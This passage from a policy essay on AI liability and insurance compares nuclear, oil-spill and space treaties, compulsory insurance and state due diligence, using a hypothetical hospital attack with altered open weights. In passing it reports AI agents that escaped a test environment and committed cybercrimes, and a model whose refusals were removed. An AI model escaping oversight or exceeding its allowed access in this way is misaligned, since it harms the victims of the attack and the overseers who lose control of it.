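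Trout also finds that insurers work better under clear and strict liability. Under a fault rule, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence or comply on paper, whereas under a strict rule it has to prevent accidents to save money. This favours absolute liability, but only if insurers will sell the cover.

Trout does not expect insurers to offer enough cover by themselves. The largest policies against property damage and liability cover a few billion dollars each, and a company that combined several could reach perhaps $20 billion. The $5 billion in the example is therefore feasible, but cover for a $100 billion catastrophe is not. At the end of 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements and copyright claims. However, few policies mentioned AI, and insurers were starting to exclude it. Policies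 almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so a developer could be uninsured for the kind of disaster the ARCH Act targets.

Trout's preferred remedy is a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual. The law would bar a developer from relying solely on an insurer of its own, since a company that insures itself transfers no risk. The mutual's members would have good reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

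How much such a law would add depends on what developers could pay without it. Trout thought that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could absorb a $20 billion bill, that several smaller developers could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to rely on their investors. Trout used figures from 2025, when Anthropic's yearly revenue was about $2 billion and growing fast, so these judgements may already be out of date.

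Insurers would probably have more influence over accidents like the July break-in than over the hospital attack. Trout's 2025 example of a suitable risk was a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did the following year. An insurer could have inspected the test environment and insisted that OpenAI switch on its monitoring system. In the original hospital case, a criminal used downloaded weights, and insurers find it much harder to reduce losses that people cause on purpose.

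Open weights also create what insurers call long-tail risks, where claims arrive many years after the event that caused them. Asbestos is the best-known example. Many modern policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a developer would have to keep renewing its policy for as long as copies were in use. The insurer could refuse to renew once the model had proved dangerous.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the cost of insurance strengthens or weakens the case for strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the mainstream theory favours strict liability partly because it leaves out how liability affects insurance. Geistfeld thinks strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth to them. This argument seems strongest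 when the victims are also customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, and weaker for the hospital's patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether enterprise liability should apply, asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails this test because a market crash hurts every customer at once and the adviser cannot prevent it. Open weights are a mixed case. The developer can reduce the risk before release but hardly at all afterwards, and thousands of copies may share the same dangerous ability, so many claims could arrive together.

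### What modifiers, users and victims would do

A rule that makes the original developer pay for all harm may make others less careful. Suppose a modifier could spend $200,000 a year checking its customers' identities, which would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.01 percentage points. The checks would reduce the public's expected harm by $1 million a year, but under this rule the modifier would save nothing by making them.

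Making the modifier liable too would help only if it had money to lose. A modifier with $5 billion in assets would make the checks because they would reduce its expected liability by $500,000. Company B, which could raise only $1 million, would save just $100 by making them. Exempting small firms from strict liability would therefore reduce their care less than it first seems, because most have little to lose anyway. Exempting a rich modifier would be a more serious mistake. For small firms, a licence condition or compulsory insurance would do more to encourage care than the threat of liability they couldn't pay.

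Developers can sometimes use contracts to restore users' incentive to take care. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university, and fears that a rule imposing liability anyway would discourage such projects. But the developer knows the university and could require it to test the model, carry insurance and repay any damages the developer owed. It could set the same terms for customers of a hosted model and cut off those who took risks. It has no such control over strangers who download open weights.

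*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers only discrimination claims that result from an important decision materially influenced by AI. Dividing liability this way gives both a reason to be careful. It would work less well for the hospital, because the developer's training and the stranger's alteration were each nearly useless without the other. The stranger's share would also go unpaid if each party paid only its own.

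Victims can also take precautions. If the developer had to pay for every loss, the hospital would have less financial reason to buy good backups, and a defence limited to gross negligence would apply only to the worst neglect. The effect on the hospital's precautions is probably small, since it also wants to protect its patients and many attackers don't use an AI model that the rule would cover. Reducing the hospital's award in proportion to its own carelessness would correct most of the remaining effect. Barring its claim if it was mostly to blame might not work as intended. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault when doing so would leave them with nothing.

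## Other liability treaties: alternatives to making the state pay

The space treaty has no compulsory insurance, cap on liability or fund for victims. The treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills have compulsory insurance, liability caps and a second source of money, and they make a company pay first, instead of a government. When the company's share runs out, further compensation for a nuclear accident comes mainly from the state where the plant stands, while for an oil spill it comes from companies that receive oil by sea. Only the oil spill system, applied to AI, could therefore easily compensate victims of a model from a country that refused to join.

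### Nuclear accidents: the operator, then governments

The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mostly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to the rest of the world. Under both, a victim claims only against the operator of the plant and need not prove fault. If a supplier's defective valve caused the accident, the supplier owes the victim nothing. The operator must carry insurance or other security. The UK government's *Nuclear Third Party Liability limits for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* explains the bargain, in which victims need prove only harm, operators get a liability small enough to insure, and suppliers are safe from claims. The space treaty's drafters considered channelling liability to the operator in this way and decided against it.

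Revised versions of the Paris Convention and its supplement, the Brussels Convention, took effect on 1 January 2022. They make the nuclear operator liable for at least €700 million, and public funds raise the total to €1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). If an accident at a French plant did €1.4 billion of damage, the operator would pay the first €700 million, France the next €500 million, and the members of the Brussels Convention together the last €200 million.

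A government may set a lower liability limit for a less dangerous nuclear site, but it must then make up the difference, as the UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* explains. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that a government that wanted to protect a small developer would do so at its own expense rather than the victims'.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) shows that limits on operators' liability vary widely between countries. China, which the table lists under none of the conventions, caps liability at 300 million yuan, though that entry dates from 2011. Germany sets no cap but requires €2.5 billion in financial security. Finland's operators have unlimited liability for damage in Finland but are liable for at most €1.2 billion for damage abroad. An AI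 treaty that allowed such a distinction would let a country with many developers protect its own hospitals better than foreign ones.

The United States has the largest nuclear liability arrangement. The operator of a large reactor carries $500 million of insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors in the country owe up to $158 million per reactor, which comes to almost $14.9 billion from 94 reactors. They pay this second layer only after an accident.

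No major disaster has yet fallen under the conventions. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them during the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and neither did Japan when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. But Japanese law already made the operator, TEPCO, liable without fault and without a cap. By April 2025 it had paid about 11.55 trillion yen, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025).

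TEPCO could never have paid that sum alone. By 23 July 2026 it had received 188.9 billion yen under an indemnity contract and 11.55 trillion yen in grants from a state-backed corporation, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Grants made up 98 per cent of the total. The corporation is supposed to recover much of the grant money from TEPCO and other nuclear operators over many years. Japan now requires 120 billion yen of security for a large reactor, about 1 per cent of what TEPCO has needed for compensation.

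Unlimited liability therefore helped the victims mainly because the government kept the company in business. A cap would not have reduced the damage from the accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), an article on frontier AI, makes a similar point about the American cap, which helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm. An AI developer could expect less government help than TEPCO received if most of its victims lived abroad and could not vote in its country's elections.

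### Oil spills: the shipowner, then the industry

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the owner of a tanker is strictly liable for oil pollution up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must insure against this liability. The owner has a few defences, including war, an exceptional natural disaster and deliberate damage by an outsider.

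A separate fund, the 1992 Fund, pays when the owner's money is not enough, when nobody can make the owner pay, or when the owner has a defence such as sabotage. The fund can refuse to pay for damage caused by war. According to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026), its limit for one spill, including the owner's share, is 203 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. States can also join a Supplementary Fund that raises the total to SDR 750 million, which IOPC Funds (2025) valued at about £780 million at the end of 2024. The money comes from companies, such as refiners, that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea.

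The funds have dealt with more than 150 spills since October 1978, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In February 2023 the tanker Princess Empress suffered engine failure in the Philippines and spilled its oil. The fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office, which had registered 40,842 claims by the end of 2025, mostly from the fishing industry. The average claim was for about 98,000 pesos, less than $2,000. By then 36,873 claims had received a payment, and the fund itself had paid 2.4 billion pesos. An attack through a widely used model could produce just as many claims too small for a foreign ministry to pursue.

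The system can also be slow. The ship Bow Jubail spilled fuel oil in Rotterdam in June 2018, and by the end of 2025 the fund's experts had assessed only 20 of the 44 claims in the court proceedings.

The spill most like the hospital case happened off Tobago in February 2024, when the barge Gulfstream capsized and released an estimated 4,652 tonnes of oil. The barge had no insurer, and investigators still cannot establish who owned it. Authorities in Angola arrested the tug involved, but it escaped and has not been recaptured. The fund had nevertheless paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025.

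A similar fund for AI could pay the hospital without anyone finding the stranger or identifying the original developer. The hospital would only have to show that an AI model had done the damage. Hugging Face could have met that test in July 2026, before OpenAI came forward. The test would still cause disputes, because many attackers use AI for some steps and ordinary software for others.

Governments worry that the oil fund may have to pay more often as old, poorly insured tankers carry sanctioned oil. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* records several delegations' concern about the financial risk. An AI fund would have this problem from the start, since most people who modify and run open weights carry no insurance.

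### Trout's nuclear model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) applied the American nuclear scheme to frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Legislators could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Liability would be capped and would not require proof of fault, and developers would have to insure against it.

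The Belgian hospital's losses are far below the ARCH Act's numerical thresholds, but the words "easily could have caused" in Trout's definition might help it. The hospital could argue that the same attack might easily have spread to a hundred hospitals. A developer could still reduce the award by proving that the hospital had failed to limit its losses.

Trout argues for a cap on liability. A company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so if the law sets a cap well above that level and requires insurance up to the cap, victims recover more than they would from unlimited liability without insurance. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive with no cap, and that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would mostly lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

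The nuclear precedent fits some AI models better than others. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant liable and exempts the company that designed the reactor. A developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July 2026, resembles the plant operator, while one that publishes weights for others to run is more like the reactor's designer. Trout relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently. That is a reasonable argument for making the developer liable, but not for exempting someone who deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

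Trout later proposed compulsory insurance that would cover each leading developer for $2 billion or more against named catastrophes. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, so a $300 million policy could cost $18 million to $30 million. Above about $500 million, the market would probably fail. Governments could then threaten to make ordinary insurers pool the risk unless developers formed a mutual. But $2 billion of cover is 1 per cent of a $200 billion cap. Trout's original proposal leaves uninsurable risks to government reinsurance or indemnities, so the public would remain the insurer of last resort.

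*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* has since proposed a similar framework. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory nuclear-style insurance, according to a November 2025 Financial Times report cited in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026).

The most detailed figures come from a July 2026 report by 37 authors, including insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the report's sketch as about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the federal government as the backstop for both. The pool would be harder to fill than its nuclear equivalent. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, about 25 times what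 an American reactor owes. They might also use similar methods and suffer similar failures at the same time.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but wait for better data on losses before starting it. For now, little insurance is available. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, and policies from specialist AI insurers stop at $50 million per customer. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries will prove exaggerated because a market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about ordinary losses, but such a market would not cover a $100 billion catastrophe.

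### Tran's doubts about an international agreement

Tran compares schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental harm. The vaccine scheme comes closest to a fund for the hospital. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. Tran thinks this approach could suit AI, where victims struggle to prove who caused the harm.

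Tran objects that under a state-backed fund, taxpayers could cover the losses while AI companies keep the profits. Governments had a strong reason to support vaccines that protected everyone, whereas private companies develop AI largely for profit. Tran thinks the case for public funding is stronger when a government is closely involved, for example by deploying the system itself.

Agreement between countries would be harder still. High insurance requirements could exclude poor countries. Countries with little AI industry might refuse to share the cost of accidents elsewhere, and the nuclear states disagreed over the same issue. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems ran separately, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically create liability to victims in the other. Countries would also have to choose a liable party among many developers, modifiers and deployers,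 some too small to pay, a choice Tran considers close to unworkable.

Above all, Tran doubts that the United States and China would agree. Each wants to stay ahead, neither can easily see what the other's developers are doing, and each may prefer to let foreigners bear the cost of accidents. These are serious obstacles, but the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the space treaty during the Cold War by leaving awards non-binding. Rivalry may therefore lead to a treaty with weak enforcement rather than no treaty.

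Tran goes too far in saying that the Paris Convention allows no exception for armed conflict. The 2004 amendments removed the exception for grave natural disasters, but operators can still escape liability for damage due directly to war, civil war or insurrection. Terrorism is not a defence. If AI law copied these rules, the developer in the hospital case would pay for an ordinary criminal's attack but could contest liability for an attack by a foreign army.

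### The designs side by side

The table compares the treaties with Trout's 2024 proposal on the six questions that any rule for the hospital must answer.

| | Space treaty | Nuclear conventions | Oil-spill conventions | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable? | Every launching State | The plant operator, with public funds above its share | The shipowner, then a fund that oil receivers pay for | The frontier developer alone |
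| For what damage? | Death, injury and property damage | Death, injury and property damage, and under the revised texts some economic and environmental loss | Pollution, clean-up, prevention and lost income | Harm from a Critical AI Occurrence |
| To whom? | Foreign victims, through a State | Victims at home and in other member states, with varying rules for the rest | Anyone harmed in a member state | Third parties |
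| With what defences? | The claimant side's gross negligence or intent | War, and sometimes the victim's gross negligence | Several for the owner, fewer for the fund | The victim's failure to limit losses or wrongful conduct |
| Up to what amount? | No limit | At least €700 million from the operator and up to €1.5 billion in all under the revised Paris and Brussels conventions | SDR 203 million, or SDR 750 million with the Supplementary Fund | A cap above what developers could pay |
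| How is payment enforced? | Diplomacy, then an award that is usually only a recommendation | Courts, normally in the country of the accident | A claims office, or courts where the damage happened | Courts and compulsory insurance |

The nuclear treaties' rule that claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened would need rewriting for AI models. A reactor accident happens at the reactor, so victims usually know which courts to use. In the hospital case, the developer might argue that the accident was the model's release in its own country, while the hospital would argue that it was the attack on its network. The oil convention avoids this dispute by sending claims to the courts where the damage occurred.

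Time limits differ too. Tran notes that the Paris Convention generally allows ten years for property claims and that its 2004 amendments allow thirty for injuries, because radiation can cause disease decades later. Oil claimants have three years from the damage and at most six from the spill. If time limits like these ran from a model's release, a victim could lose a claim before the attack happened. An AI treaty should start the time limit for claims at the attack and set a separate limit on how long after release a developer remains liable.

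### A Chinese model altered and run abroad

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a frontier model. A stranger in a third country trains away its refusals and uses it to attack the Belgian hospital, causing $45 million in losses. If China had joined an AI treaty with a launching State rule, Belgium could claim the whole sum from China without proving that anyone was careless.

Supporters of such a rule can point out that only China can control what the company does before publication. A government that expected to pay could make the company test and insure the model first, much as space-launching states do with satellite companies. China could also pay a bill that would bankrupt the developer. Governments seem to end up paying for the worst disasters anyway, as happened after Fukushima, so it may be better to define the obligation beforehand and charge companies for it.

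It is unclear how much supervision the rule would produce. China might accept occasional foreign claims as a cost of spreading its technology. CSIS reports that China has organised four ministries to expand insurance for AI, with state-controlled insurers and a national risk reserve, so that companies will adopt AI faster. A government that already helps insure AI risks at home could in principle extend that cover to foreign victims. But the same policy gives it a strong reason not to slow its developers down.

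Making the state pay also makes taxpayers the insurers of a private company. China could recover its money from the developer, but only up to what the developer owned. The arrangement looks stranger with open weights, because Chinese taxpayers would be insuring the conduct of Americans and Europeans who downloaded the model for free. A government liable for every release would also have a reason to control them all, and it might block useful models along with dangerous ones or demand access to companies' unpublished work.

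The largest obstacle is getting states to consent. Suppose altered models did $1 billion of damage across borders each year, and those built on Chinese base models caused 70 per cent of it, matching their share of new derivatives in February 2026. China would owe $700 million. If a fifth of the remaining damage fell on Chinese victims, China would receive $60 million. In the space negotiations, the two main launching powers faced similar risks from each other's satellites. China would expect to pay far more than it received, though it might accept liability with a low cap in return for foreign customers' trust.

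A nuclear-style treaty would do little for Belgium if China stayed out. It would not oblige the Chinese developer to insure or Chinese courts to enforce a Belgian judgment. If the treaty also freed modifiers and hosts from liability, the hospital would be worse off than under ordinary law, unless that exemption applied only when the developer's country had joined.

An oil-style fund would still work, because the oil fund pays for damage in a member state whatever flag the ship flies. Belgium and other likely victims could set up the fund by themselves and charge companies that run large amounts of AI in their countries, including cloud providers. If those companies spent $100 billion a year on running models, a levy of 0.045 per cent would cover the hospital's $45 million. The oil fund has 123 member states, even though China applies it only to Hong Kong and the United States is only an observer.

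The levy, however, would do almost nothing to make the Chinese developer more careful. Member states could add some pressure by copying another part of the oil system, which requires tankers, wherever they are registered, to have proof of insurance to use members' ports. Members could similarly forbid websites that distribute models and cloud companies that run them to offer a frontier model whose developer had no insurance. Honest businesses would mostly obey, which would put commercial pressure on the developer. The stranger could still get the weights from an unofficial copy, and the fund would then have to pay, as the oil fund did for the Gulfstream.

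### The duty to take care that already exists

Even without a new treaty, general international law also requires China, like every other state, to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. This duty, called due diligence, is weaker than the launching State rule because a state that took reasonable care has not broken it, even if the harm was enormous.

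In the classic case, British warships struck mines in 1946 in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, so Albania should have warned the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. Hailbronner contrasts this with the Trail Smelter case, where the tribunal required payment for future damage from the smelter's fumes even if the smelter obeyed the tribunal's controls. Lawyers have used the first case to argue for fault liability and the second to argue for a stricter standard. In 1970, Hailbronner found no agreement on the general rule and saw that as a good reason to write a space treaty.

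The duty can extend to what private companies do. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the necessary measures to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. By analogy, Belgium could argue that China should have regulated the release of dangerous weights. China would answer that emissions cause harm directly, whereas this model caused harm only after a stranger outside China altered it and chose to attack a hospital.

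Tran does not explain how this duty would apply to AI, but two of the article's points are relevant. Tran argues that even careful assessments cannot reliably predict what happens when people adapt a model and use it. If so, a government could often say it had no reason to expect the particular harm. Tran also warns that countries with little capacity to supervise AI may become unintended sources of damage abroad. A duty of reasonable care requires less of such a country than of China or the United States, so victims might have no claim against it even when better supervision would have prevented the attack.

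Belgium's best case would need Chinese officials to have received specific warnings before publication, for example that anyone could remove the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars and that the altered model could break into hospital networks. If they then let the release go ahead without further tests, Belgium could reasonably call that careless. If they learned of the danger only after publication, they could not recall the weights, but they could warn other governments and share the test results, much as Albania should have warned the ships.

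Even if Belgium proved carelessness, it would still have to show that the carelessness caused the harm. On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to compensate 103 people over the Fukushima evacuations, regardless of whether it had been negligent. The court held that the Japanese government was not responsible, because the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The court applied Japanese law, but China could likewise argue that the stranger might have removed the refusals from a better-tested model too. Belgium would also need a tribunal to hear its claim, and China does not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction.

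The existing duty is therefore a poor way to get the hospital paid. It may be more useful before an attack, when one government can ask another to investigate a dangerous release or share what it knows about one. An AI treaty could make the duty precise by requiring each country to set up a contact office and answer such requests within a few days. China and the United States might accept this more readily than unlimited liability.
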